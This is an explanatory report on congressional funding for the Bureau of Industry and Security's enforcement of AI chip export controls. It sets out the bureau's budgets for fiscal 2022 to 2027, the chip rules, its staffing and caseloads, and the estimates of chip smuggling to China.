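# House Appropriations Funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls

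## The bureau, the chip controls and the subcommittee that funds them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It writes the rules, decides licence applications and investigates people who ship without a licence. Since October 2022, its rules have restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. Congress funds the bureau through a single paragraph in an annual spending bill. The House version of that bill starts in the Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (the CJS subcommittee). Hal Rogers, a Kentucky Republican, chairs the subcommittee, and Grace Meng of New York is its ranking member, or senior Democrat.

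### Licensing and enforcement

Export Administration, the licensing arm, drafts the regulations and employs the engineers and analysts who decide whether a given item may go to a given buyer. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The arm also has duties that have little to do with chips. It handles treaty inspections and investigates whether imports threaten national security under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which can lead to tariffs (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). A larger BIS budget therefore doesn't necessarily mean more money for chip enforcement.

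Export Enforcement is the bureau's investigative arm. Its agents are federal law enforcement officers who take a case from the first lead to a charge or a penalty. Criminal cases go to Justice Department prosecutors, while BIS imposes the penalty itself in administrative cases. BIS reported that in fiscal 2025 its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions and it completed 53 administrative actions. Chips are only part of the caseload. Those convicted that year included people who had sent firearms to Mexico, a precision grinding machine to Russia and aircraft parts to Venezuela.

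An export control officer is a BIS employee stationed at a US embassy or consulate. According to Kamlager-Dove (2026), *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, these officers carry out most end-use checks, which verify that an exported item is being used as the licence and the regulations require. A pre-licence check tests whether the foreign buyer is genuine and reliable before anything is shipped, while a post-shipment verification tests whether delivered goods are where they should be. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and 1,786 of them were post-shipment verifications. Almost every check therefore took place after the goods had gone abroad, when an officer can discover that a server is missing but has little power to get it back.

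The bureau's enforcement and licensing arms depend on each other. An agent who suspects an illegal chip export needs an engineer to establish what the chip can do and whether it required a licence. When he asked for more technical staff on the licensing side, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that their assessments "form the basis for enforcement actions" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

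### The chip controls since 2022

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes one aim as strangling China's AI and supercomputing industries by denying them high-end chips. Enforcement staff now had to watch for shipments to China of any chip above set limits on processing power and on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data.

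Buyers could get around the limits by using more of the weaker chips, and manufacturers could understate interconnect speed or sell chips whose speed the customer could adjust after the sale, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts. BIS tightened the tests a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement has also depended on the buyer's corporate parent, according to Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). D:5 is the group of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. A subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needs a licence for these chips even when it operates in a third country, so investigators who had been checking destinations now had to check ownership as well.

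In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies to its Entity List, the register of foreign parties that cannot receive controlled items without a licence. It also published new "red flags", warning signs that oblige an exporter to ask more questions before shipping, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The additions gave agents more parties to screen for, and the red flags made violations easier to prove, because an exporter who ignored a published warning sign has more difficulty claiming ignorance.

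In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into three tiers for chip licensing. The Trump administration disliked the rule, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. A companion rule remains in effect. It requires chip foundries and packaging firms to vet their customers, which gives enforcement staff a paper trail that starts at the factory, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains. But BIS left the abandoned rule on the books for another eighteen months, and exporters were unsure which older duties still applied. In May 2026 the bureau had to issue guidance confirming that the requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had never lapsed. Such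 doubt makes it harder for agents to build a criminal case, which depends on showing that the exporter broke the law wilfully.

Policy on direct sales to China tightened, then loosened. In April 2025, BIS restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip built to fit under the earlier limits. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant it licences. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of the more powerful Nvidia H200 and its equivalents. It caps eligible chips' memory bandwidth and sets a ceiling of 21,000 on their "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

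The permission comes with conditions that BIS has to verify. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users in China and seven other places. Investigators also have to track where a chip is going, because under the rule an H200 bound for a Chinese firm's data centre in China may qualify for a licence, but one bound for the same firm's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China as of 22 April 2026.

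Cloud computing was the remaining gap in the controls. BIS had advised in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use a foreign data centre to access chips that it could not lawfully buy, as the law firm Wiley set out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that gap by restricting the supply of chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined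 TPP of 12,000,000, counted across data centres that are linked to work as one. Fewer than 600 chips at the January rule's TPP ceiling would reach it.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that chips sent there might be diverted to forbidden buyers. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

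An enforcement officer on a post-shipment visit can count servers and read serial numbers, but these checks do not reveal that a Chinese company is renting the chips, because the chips are still where the paperwork lists them. The evidence is in customer contracts, ownership records and usage logs, most of them held privately abroad. The duty also continues after delivery, because a data centre can trigger the licence requirement years later by taking on a large Chinese customer.

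The Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, not BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS still has to enforce the rule with the agents and officers that Congress funds.

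### From request to law

Congress funds BIS each year, and the current round, for fiscal 2027, illustrates most of the process. A fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. The President first submits a nonbinding budget request, and BIS sends Congress a document that lists the positions and dollars requested for each arm of the bureau.

Lutnick argued before the CJS subcommittee on 23 April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The subcommittee held its markup, the session at which members vote on the text of the bill, on 30 April. The chairman's draft usually survives this stage largely intact. In *Rogers Remarks at FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill* (2026), the chairman thanked Meng for her "continued partnership",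 but the full committee approved the bill only narrowly, by 32 to 28 on 13 May, as the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) records. The committee sent the bill towards the House floor two days later.

On the House floor, any member may propose changes within the limits the House sets for the debate. The Senate prepares its own bill through its own subcommittee, without waiting for the House. For fiscal 2026, the Senate committee finished on 17 July 2025, eight weeks before the House committee filed its report. It proposed a smaller increase for BIS than the House version, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Negotiators then agree on one text, both chambers pass it, and the President signs it. BIS can spend only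 the amount in that law, called the enacted level.

Congress often misses the 1 October deadline for full-year funding and instead passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually holds agencies to the previous year's rate of spending. Fiscal 2027 began under a stopgap, and the current one runs through 11 December 2026. Lawmakers can include an exception for a particular programme, called an anomaly. Until Congress approves more money for BIS through a full-year law or an anomaly, the bureau cannot hire agents using an increase that exists only in a committee's bill. If Congress passes neither a full-year law nor a stopgap, much of the government closes. The closure in late 2025 lasted 43 days and slowed the bureau's licence reviews.

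### Reading the bill

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the fiscal 2027 bill, gives BIS one sum for "operations and administration" and does not divide it between licensing and enforcement. More detailed instructions go in the committee report that accompanies a bill. The report is not law, but agencies normally follow it because they will ask the same members for money the next year. In July 2025, for example, the Senate Appropriations Committee backed a proposal urging BIS to set up cash rewards for people who report illegal exports of AI chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). The bill text already lets BIS spend money on awards to informers, so urging of this kind presses the bureau to use a power it has.

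A bill can also give its report legal force by referring to it. H.R. 8845 does so for another Commerce agency, the Economic Development Administration, whose grants must follow the amounts in a table in the report. The BIS paragraph contains no such reference.

An agency must ordinarily commit its annual appropriation by 30 September or lose it, but money that is "available until expended" has no deadline. H.R. 8845 would give BIS $450 million, of which $180 million would be available until expended. This matters because the bureau wants to recruit, and recruitment, vetting and training can easily run past the end of a fiscal year. BIS had both kinds of money in fiscal 2024. It began that year with about $10.3 million left over from earlier years, ended it with $1.1 million to carry forward and let a further $0.9 million expire.

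An emergency designation exempts an appropriation from the caps on total spending. Congress must apply it in the law and the President must also apply it, so an amount can appear in a signed act and never reach the agency. Members like the designation because the money does not have to come out of another programme. At the May markup, Norma Torres, a California Democrat, sought $4.32 billion in emergency-designated disaster aid for the Economic Development Administration. The committee rejected the motion 31 to 27, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026).

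### Who funds and who oversees

The appropriators decide how much BIS may spend, while the House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees the bureau and writes the export control statutes it carries out. In one week of April 2026, for example, Foreign Affairs advanced a set of export control bills on Wednesday, and Lutnick asked the CJS subcommittee for the agents on Thursday. The House had already passed another export control bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (Wise, 2026) notes that the act has implications for cloud providers and data centre operators as well as hardware makers. Such a law can add to what agents must police without funding any more agents.

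Foreign Affairs holds hearings on the bureau's budget. Kessler defended the fiscal 2027 request there on 14 July 2026 and told members that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. Members could question him about the requested amount, but Rogers's committee had written its own figure into H.R. 8845 two months earlier.

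## What was requested and what Congress provided, fiscal 2022 to 2027

Congress gave BIS $141 million for fiscal 2022, in a law enacted about seven months before the first chip rule. It raised the regular appropriation to $191 million for fiscal 2023 and kept it there for the next two years, without adjusting for inflation, while the number of chip rules grew.

The Trump administration has since asked for much more. The table shows the enacted level for each year in millions of dollars. For the two years in which the administration has sought a large increase, it also shows the request and the committee bills.

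| Fiscal year | Request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | – | 141 |
| 2023 | – | – | – | 191 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 191 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 191 (171 without the emergency money that the White House withheld) |
| 2026 | 303 | 303 | 211 | 235 |
| 2027 | 450 | 450 | 414.189 | Undecided |

### The emergency money withheld in 2025

Congress provided BIS $191 million for fiscal 2025, but $20 million of it never became available. The Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act designated that $20 million as emergency funding, and the President did not add his own required designation.

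On 24 March 2025, President Trump designated 16 of the act's emergency appropriations and refused the other 11, worth nearly $3 billion. The White House's *Presidential Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement* (2025) lists the 16, which include money for the Drug Enforcement Administration, NASA and rental assistance, but not for BIS. In his message, Trump called the other 11 designations improper and said they came from a June 2023 "side deal" to get around the spending caps. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had advised him that "None of the spending is truly for emergency needs", so it seems unlikely that Trump chose the 16 for their urgency.

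The bureau's $20 million was less than 1% of the refused money, and the message does not mention export controls. BIS seems to have lost the money in a wider fight over spending caps. Within weeks, the administration used its next budget to ask Congress for the largest increase in the bureau's history, which supports that reading.

Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Patty Murray, its senior Democrat, challenged the partial designation in a letter of 27 March (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025). The fiscal 2025 act carried over a condition from the previous year's laws that emergency money becomes available "only if the President subsequently so designates all such amounts", as Murray's office quotes it. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, told Vought that Congress had used this all-or-nothing condition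 for more than twenty years and that he had applied it correctly during Trump's first term.

The second objection was that the freeze would damage BIS. Elizabeth Warren and five other Democratic senators wrote to Vought that it removed 10.5% of the bureau's budget and would "impair essential enforcement activities", according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. They asked him to justify the freeze legally and explain its effect on operations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, sent its own protest. The letters predicted harm but did not document any investigation BIS had dropped or any post it had left empty, which would have been difficult a week after the decision.

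The two objections suggest different remedies. If the condition is all-or-nothing, the President could have released the bureau's $20 million only by designating all 27 appropriations, and refusing even one made the 16 he had approved unavailable too.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, adopted that reading twenty months later. GAO's *Application of the Antideficiency Act*, decision B-337988 of 17 November 2026, held that the partial designation had released none of the emergency money. GAO found that the Justice Department, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and NASA had spent some of that emergency money and so violated the Antideficiency Act, the law against spending money before it is legally available.

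The decision gives BIS no claim to the $20 million, because under GAO's interpretation the bureau's share was unavailable for the same reason as every other recipient's. The decision also came more than thirteen months after fiscal 2025 ended. In practice, it matters to BIS for future budgets, because an increase that Congress labels as emergency money depends on what the President does with every other emergency item in the same law.

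### Fiscal 2026: a rise of 59% or 77%

The administration asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026. Kessler told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in June 2025 that it was "the single largest investment in BIS history" (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). The House Appropriations Committee put the full amount in the bill it released on 14 July.

The size of that increase depends on whether the base includes the withheld money. Against the enacted level of $191 million, $303 million is a rise of $112 million, or 59%. Without the withheld $20 million, the base is $171 million and the rise is $132 million, or 77%. Both dollar figures appear in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The 59% figure better measures how far the House committee went beyond what Congress had last approved, while the 77% figure is closer to the change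 BIS managers would have seen in the money they could use.

The Senate committee proposed $211 million, only $20 million above the 2025 enacted level. Because the White House had withheld $20 million, about half of the increase in usable funding would have restored what BIS had lost.

Negotiators settled on $235 million, $24 million above the Senate figure and $68 million below the House one. That was 23% more than the 2025 enacted level and 37% more than BIS had been able to spend.

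The money also came late. The House committee's bill, H.R. 5342, had been on the House calendar since September 2025, but Congress instead funded BIS through H.R. 6938, which combined three annual spending bills. That bill became Public Law 119-74 on 23 January 2026, according to LegiList, leaving BIS about eight months of the fiscal year to use the full year's increase.

### The two bills for fiscal 2027

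Legis1 reports that for fiscal 2027 the administration asked to raise BIS's budget by $215 million, from $235 million to $450 million, which would nearly double it in one year. The House committee again provided the full request, both in the April draft prepared for its subcommittee (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) and in H.R. 8845, which the full committee reported on 15 May.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill six months later, on 12 November, as one of a batch of five. It would give BIS $414.189 million, 92% of the request and 76% more than the bureau received for fiscal 2026.

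The Senate Appropriations Committee's figure for BIS rose by 96% from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2027, while its total for the whole Commerce, Justice and Science bill rose by less than 2%. The committee's *Senate Report 119-44* put that total at $79.7 billion for fiscal 2026, and it is $81.1 billion for fiscal 2027. The House and Senate committees were $92 million apart on the bureau for fiscal 2026 and are about $36 million apart, on a much larger sum, for fiscal 2027.

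The House and Senate bills differ more over how long BIS may keep the money. The House bill makes $180 million, or 40% of the total, available until expended. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft (2026) does so for $94 million, or 23%. BIS would have to commit the remaining $270 million in the House bill, or about $320 million in the Senate's, by 30 September 2027. The Senate would give BIS less money overall but require it to commit about $50 million more by that date. The House terms are easier to meet for a bureau that wants to recruit.

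The rest of the bill will affect where the final number lands. The House committee had less to spend, $77.3 billion in all, which it describes as $670 million below the 2026 level. It gave several of the bureau's neighbours in the Commerce Department less than the Senate would:

| Account (millions of dollars) | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 450 | 414.2 |
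| International Trade Administration | 440 | 590 |
| Economic development grants | 256.5 | 357.8 |
| Minority Business Development Agency | 13.5 | 50 |
| Periodic censuses and programmes | 1,201.8 | 1,623 |

BIS is the only account in this group for which the House figure is higher than the Senate's. Senate negotiators will want money for the census and export promotion, and could take some of it from the $36 million difference between the two BIS figures. The final fiscal 2026 amount fell between the two committees' figures. If that happens again, BIS will receive at least $414 million, but negotiators don't have to stay within that range.

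### Instructions on how to spend it

Neither bill reserves money for enforcing AI chip export controls. The House and Senate paragraphs on BIS are identical except for the sums, and neither mentions semiconductors or sets a minimum for enforcement spending. In both bills, the preceding paragraph does set such a minimum for the International Trade Administration, which must spend at least $16.4 million on enforcing duties on unfairly priced or subsidised Chinese imports.

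The remaining tool is persuasion, mostly through report language. The most specific instruction on chips is still the Senate committee's July 2025 call for rewards to informers. The amendment behind that call describes illegal chip exports as a "growing national security threat", according to Export Compliance Daily.

For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* groups BIS with the trade and economic development agencies, which it says protect national security and help businesses compete. It also requires every agency in the bill, including BIS, to tell the committee at once if a programme runs more than 10% over cost, and calls on them all to cut non-essential travel. BIS may therefore have to justify sending officers abroad to inspect servers, though it could reasonably argue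 that such trips are essential.

The House committee says its increase is meant to "fully support President Trump's export control strategy". Its summary of the bill also lists an order on promoting exports of American AI technology among the presidential orders the bill supports. The committee is therefore paying to enforce whatever the administration decides to restrict, and has not tied the $450 million to any particular level of restriction on chips.

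### Why the 32 to 28 vote says little about BIS

The House committee's narrow vote of 13 May 2026 is weak evidence that members were divided over doubling the bureau's budget, because the vote was on the entire bill. Members had to accept or reject BIS funding together with provisions that loosen federal gun rules, bar the use of Justice Department money for abortions and end diversity programmes. A Democrat who wanted the full $450 million might have voted against the bill because of the gun provisions.

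The markup shows no dispute over BIS's funding. The House Appropriations Committee lists seven adopted amendments, on subjects such as crime victims and data brokers, and describes none of them as concerning BIS. The bureau's two figures did not change between the April draft and the end of the full committee's session. Democrats had also been the loudest critics of the $20 million loss a year earlier. The committee never voted separately on BIS, so the margin of such a vote is unknown, but the 32 to 28 split is not evidence of opposition to the money.

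### The stopgap and the 11 December deadline

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October with neither bill enacted. Heckman (2026), in *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*, reported on 1 September that the House had passed a continuing resolution to cover such a delay. BIS is operating at the previous year's rate of $235 million a year, while both committees propose more than $400 million.

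At $235 million a year, spread evenly, BIS has about $46 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. At $450 million a year, it would have had about $89 million. Another month under the same terms would widen the gap by roughly $18 million.

BIS would not permanently lose that difference if Congress then passed a full-year law, because the law would set the amount for the whole of fiscal 2027, but BIS would have less time to commit the money. If Congress enacted the House bill on 11 December and BIS had by then spent $46 million of its one-year money, it would have 293 days to commit the remaining $224 million, a daily pace about 19% faster than under the stopgap. Under the Senate bill, it would have to commit about $274 million in the same period, 45% faster than the stopgap pace. Each extension of the stopgap would increase the required pace and make the House bill's larger share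 of money without a deadline more useful.

An anomaly could give BIS more money before a full-year law passes. On 23 November, the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of the anomalies it wanted. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) lists the notable requests, including $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme, more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes and $2 billion for NASA's return to the Moon. BIS is not among them, but the full list could still include it, since an increase of $215 million a year would be small beside those sums and a news summary might leave it out.

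The administration has kept both routes open. A week before it sent the list, the White House called full-year funding by the deadline "on the table" (Datoc and Sivak, 2026, *Full appropriations bill before December deadline is 'on the table'*). The House bill, H.R. 8845, left committee in May, while the Senate text of 12 November is marked as a draft for the committee's use in preparing for markup. Both bills expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027. If lawmakers have not agreed on a full-year law by then, the new Congress will have to introduce its own bill and will not be bound by either the $450 million or the $414 million.

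## The case for a much larger enforcement staff

Most of the increase the administration wants for fiscal 2027 would pay for people who investigate illegal exports. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that funding for Export Enforcement would rise from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. He also said the unit "should be orders of magnitude larger". One order of magnitude would mean about 3,000 positions, so the request is modest by his own standard.

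Supporters of a much larger enforcement staff argue that smugglers are taking AI chips to China in large numbers and that BIS has too few people to pursue them. They expect more agents to catch more smugglers, at a cost that is small compared with the harm from smuggling. Lutnick went further in April, telling the CJS subcommittee that his agents stop companies and then fine them, and so "make way, way more revenue for the United States of America", according to Roll Call.

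Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had protested against the withholding of the $20 million, wrote to the leaders of both appropriations committees on 22 April 2026. In the letter, signed only by its president, Brad Carson, ARI (2026) urged Congress to fund the request in full. It argued that smuggling networks operate where local enforcement is weak and that BIS needs more officers and better technical systems to counter them.

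Members of both parties want smuggling stopped, though fewer have publicly supported a larger enforcement staff. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, backed a larger BIS budget in June 2025, when Kessler was asking for nearly 200 agents, according to Axios. In a joint letter in March 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Lutnick to investigate whether Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had misled the officials who license chip sales, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). At the July hearing on the 2027 request, Representative Young Kim, a Republican, questioned Kessler about loopholes in the rules, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026).

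### How many chips reach China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that have come to light. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist did this for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, using a probabilistic model. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models, with a range of 1% to 40%.

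A newer estimate from the research group Epoch AI covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that the smuggled computing power equals that of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

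The two figures cover different periods and use different units, so the higher one doesn't mean that smuggling has grown. Both are also uncertain. Epoch AI says it is unsure how much smuggling goes undetected and how many of the missing chips ended up in China. Still, even the low end of its range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be a serious failure of the controls. That number would support the advocates' claim that diversion is large, though the low end of CNAS's range hardly would.

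The prosecutions give firmer numbers for individual schemes. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to unlawfully export $2.5 billion of servers to China. Super Micro, an American company, made the servers, and one of the accused was a co-founder who sat on its board. BIS says its agents jointly led the investigation, and the men face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. In July, Kessler still described the case as an indictment. Quartz (2026) reported another case involving alleged exports of $160 million in H100 and H200 chips.

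ARI's letter cites such cases as proof that smugglers have taken billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. An indictment is only an accusation, and the Super Micro case accounts for most of those billions. But Nvidia, which had good reason to dispute the point, has now conceded part of it. Earlier in 2026, the company called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and described enforcement as "rigorous and effective", according to Tom's Hardware. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and blamed a many-tiered supply chain, according to Cirrone (2026), in *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*.

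Senators repeatedly asked Jensen Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them to China. He answered evasively and gave no number, Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). McGuire considered that number the most important thing the hearings could have established.

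The committee also wants to hear from Lutnick, and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Republican senator is demanding the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned Nvidia about Megaspeed (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Those letters could matter a good deal to the argument over staff if they show that the department had an early lead and did not pursue it, because the next question would be whether it lacked the people or the will to do so.

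### How thinly the staff are spread

In mid-2025, BIS had about 150 criminal investigators and 12 export control officers overseas, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). The officers worked from ten cities, but only Singapore was in South East Asia, the region through which the Super Micro servers allegedly passed. Congress has since paid for more staff. Export Enforcement had 247 positions in fiscal 2024 and 299 in fiscal 2026, including analysts and support staff. Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25.

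The bureau bases its argument mainly on caseloads. Its 2026 request says that field agents handle 23 cases each, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations usually handle six to ten. Elsewhere, the request gives 26 cases plus 19 leads per agent. BIS says the load prevents agents from addressing many potential violations.

Case counts don't measure workload, since some BIS cases involve only a handful of guns and an FBI case may well take longer. The comparison also comes from an agency asking for money. But the gap is wide enough that even if the average BIS case took only half as much work as an FBI case, 23 of them would still exceed the top of the FBI range.

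The overseas officers are just as stretched. They carried out roughly 88% of the 1,840 end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025. That is about 135 checks for each of the 12 officers, or more than two a week, in countries that may be several hours' flight apart. McGuire thinks investigators must now establish, with Nvidia and all its customers, exactly how many chips went to which data centres in South East Asia and elsewhere. He also sees the Nvidia affair as a warning against "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies". Checking what companies report would take a larger staff than BIS has now.

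It is harder to say how much larger the staff should be. GAO found that the number of positions Congress funded at BIS rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, but that the bureau had not assessed its long-term workforce needs. For fiscal 2026, BIS said that 193 more agents would reduce each agent's caseload to between six and ten. A year later, after Congress had already funded some of that growth, it asked for 290. An agency this far behind its peers can reasonably start hiring before it has worked out its ideal size, but an assessment would make the figure of 290 more persuasive.

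### What the 2027 request would buy

The request adds staff in both arms of the bureau:

| Posts requested for fiscal 2027 | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement agents | 290 | $151.9 million, including support specialists |
| Support specialists for enforcement | 23 | Included above |
| Staff to generate leads and prosecute cases | 57 | – |
| Engineers and technical experts | 38 | $11.7 million |
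| Staff for Section 232 import investigations | 40 | $20 million |

The agents and support specialists cost about $485,000 per position. That is well above a federal agent's salary, so much of it presumably pays for equipment, vehicles, travel and overseas postings. The existing enforcement unit costs about $408,000 per position.

BIS also wants 40 more officers abroad. The table already includes those posts, because the agents, support specialists and staff for leads and prosecutions account for all 370 new enforcement positions. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), a law firm's reading of the request, also includes the overseas officers in the $151.9 million. If all 40 are among the 290 agents, about 250 would remain to work cases inside the United States.

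The request would fund 1,077 positions in total, as Torres (2026) says in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. An article on Mondaq mistakenly says that BIS wants to add that many. The budget submission asks for "$450 million and 1,077 positions", as quoted by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), and the $450 million is plainly the bureau's whole budget. The previous year's submission used the same wording for 830 positions, which its tables show as a total. The new posts in the table above add up to 448, which would leave 629 existing ones, a plausible number for a bureau that had 585 in fiscal 2024.

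The number of engineers might not keep pace with the number of agents. In mid-2025, 33 technical staff supported the 150 investigators, or about one for every five. The request would add one engineer for every seven or eight new agents, so agents might wait longer for technical findings. Sheppard Mullin also points out that the request does nothing to shorten the backlog of exporters' licence applications.

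### Would more agents catch more smugglers?

Recent results suggest that staff numbers aren't the only thing that matters, and that choosing cases better can produce more of them without more agents. Indictments from BIS investigations rose from 112 in calendar 2024 to 162 in 2025, although funding for Export Enforcement barely changed, from $86 million in fiscal 2024 to $87 million in fiscal 2025. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters 2026), the assistant secretary who runs Export Enforcement told a House subcommittee that the unit had adapted by concentrating on cases likely to deter others.

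Advocates can reasonably reply that export cases can take years, so some of the 2025 indictments probably came from work by people hired with the larger budgets of fiscal 2022 and 2023. An agency can also get the benefit of setting priorities only once, and Peters said the bureau's resources were "spread thin" even after it had done so.

It is less certain that new agents would work on AI chips. GAO found that BIS spent the 2022 and 2023 increases mainly on enforcing controls against Russia and on a new office for securing the technology supply chain. The bureau's annual report lists 63 of its 65 criminal convictions for fiscal 2025 (a court sealed the other two). Of the 63, 28 involved guns, gun parts or ammunition, and none involved AI chips. The list is a poor guide to current work because prosecutors brought the main chip cases later. Peters cited recent arrests and indictments over AI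 chips in Texas and Florida. But agents may prefer a gun case they can bring to a conviction in months to a chip case that takes years and depends on records held abroad.

BIS says that hiring more agents would leave each with fewer cases and let the bureau bring more cases overall, but these two goals are in tension. In mid-2025, 150 agents with 23 cases each would have had about 3,450 cases. If that total did not grow, 343 agents would have about ten each, the top of the FBI range. The bureau could do both if agents with lighter loads closed cases much faster, which is plausible, though BIS offers no figures for it.

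The case is stronger for the overseas officers, whose output depends more directly on their numbers. An officer in Kuala Lumpur could visit Malaysian data centres that nobody now has time to inspect. BIS completed 28% more end-use checks in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024, when it reported about 1,440.

Deterrence also depends on the penalties for violators. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Peters told the subcommittee that this was too low and asked Congress to raise it, noting that the arms export law allows about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction. The fixed dollar amount matters most for small shipments, since a penalty of twice the value of a billion-dollar sale would be enough to deter most companies.

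### Do the agents pay for themselves?

Lutnick has told Congress that enforcement agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", according to Sheppard Mullin. Export Enforcement received $87 million in fiscal 2025, Peters testified, and generated $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. Together that is 3.2 times its funding, near the low end of Lutnick's range.

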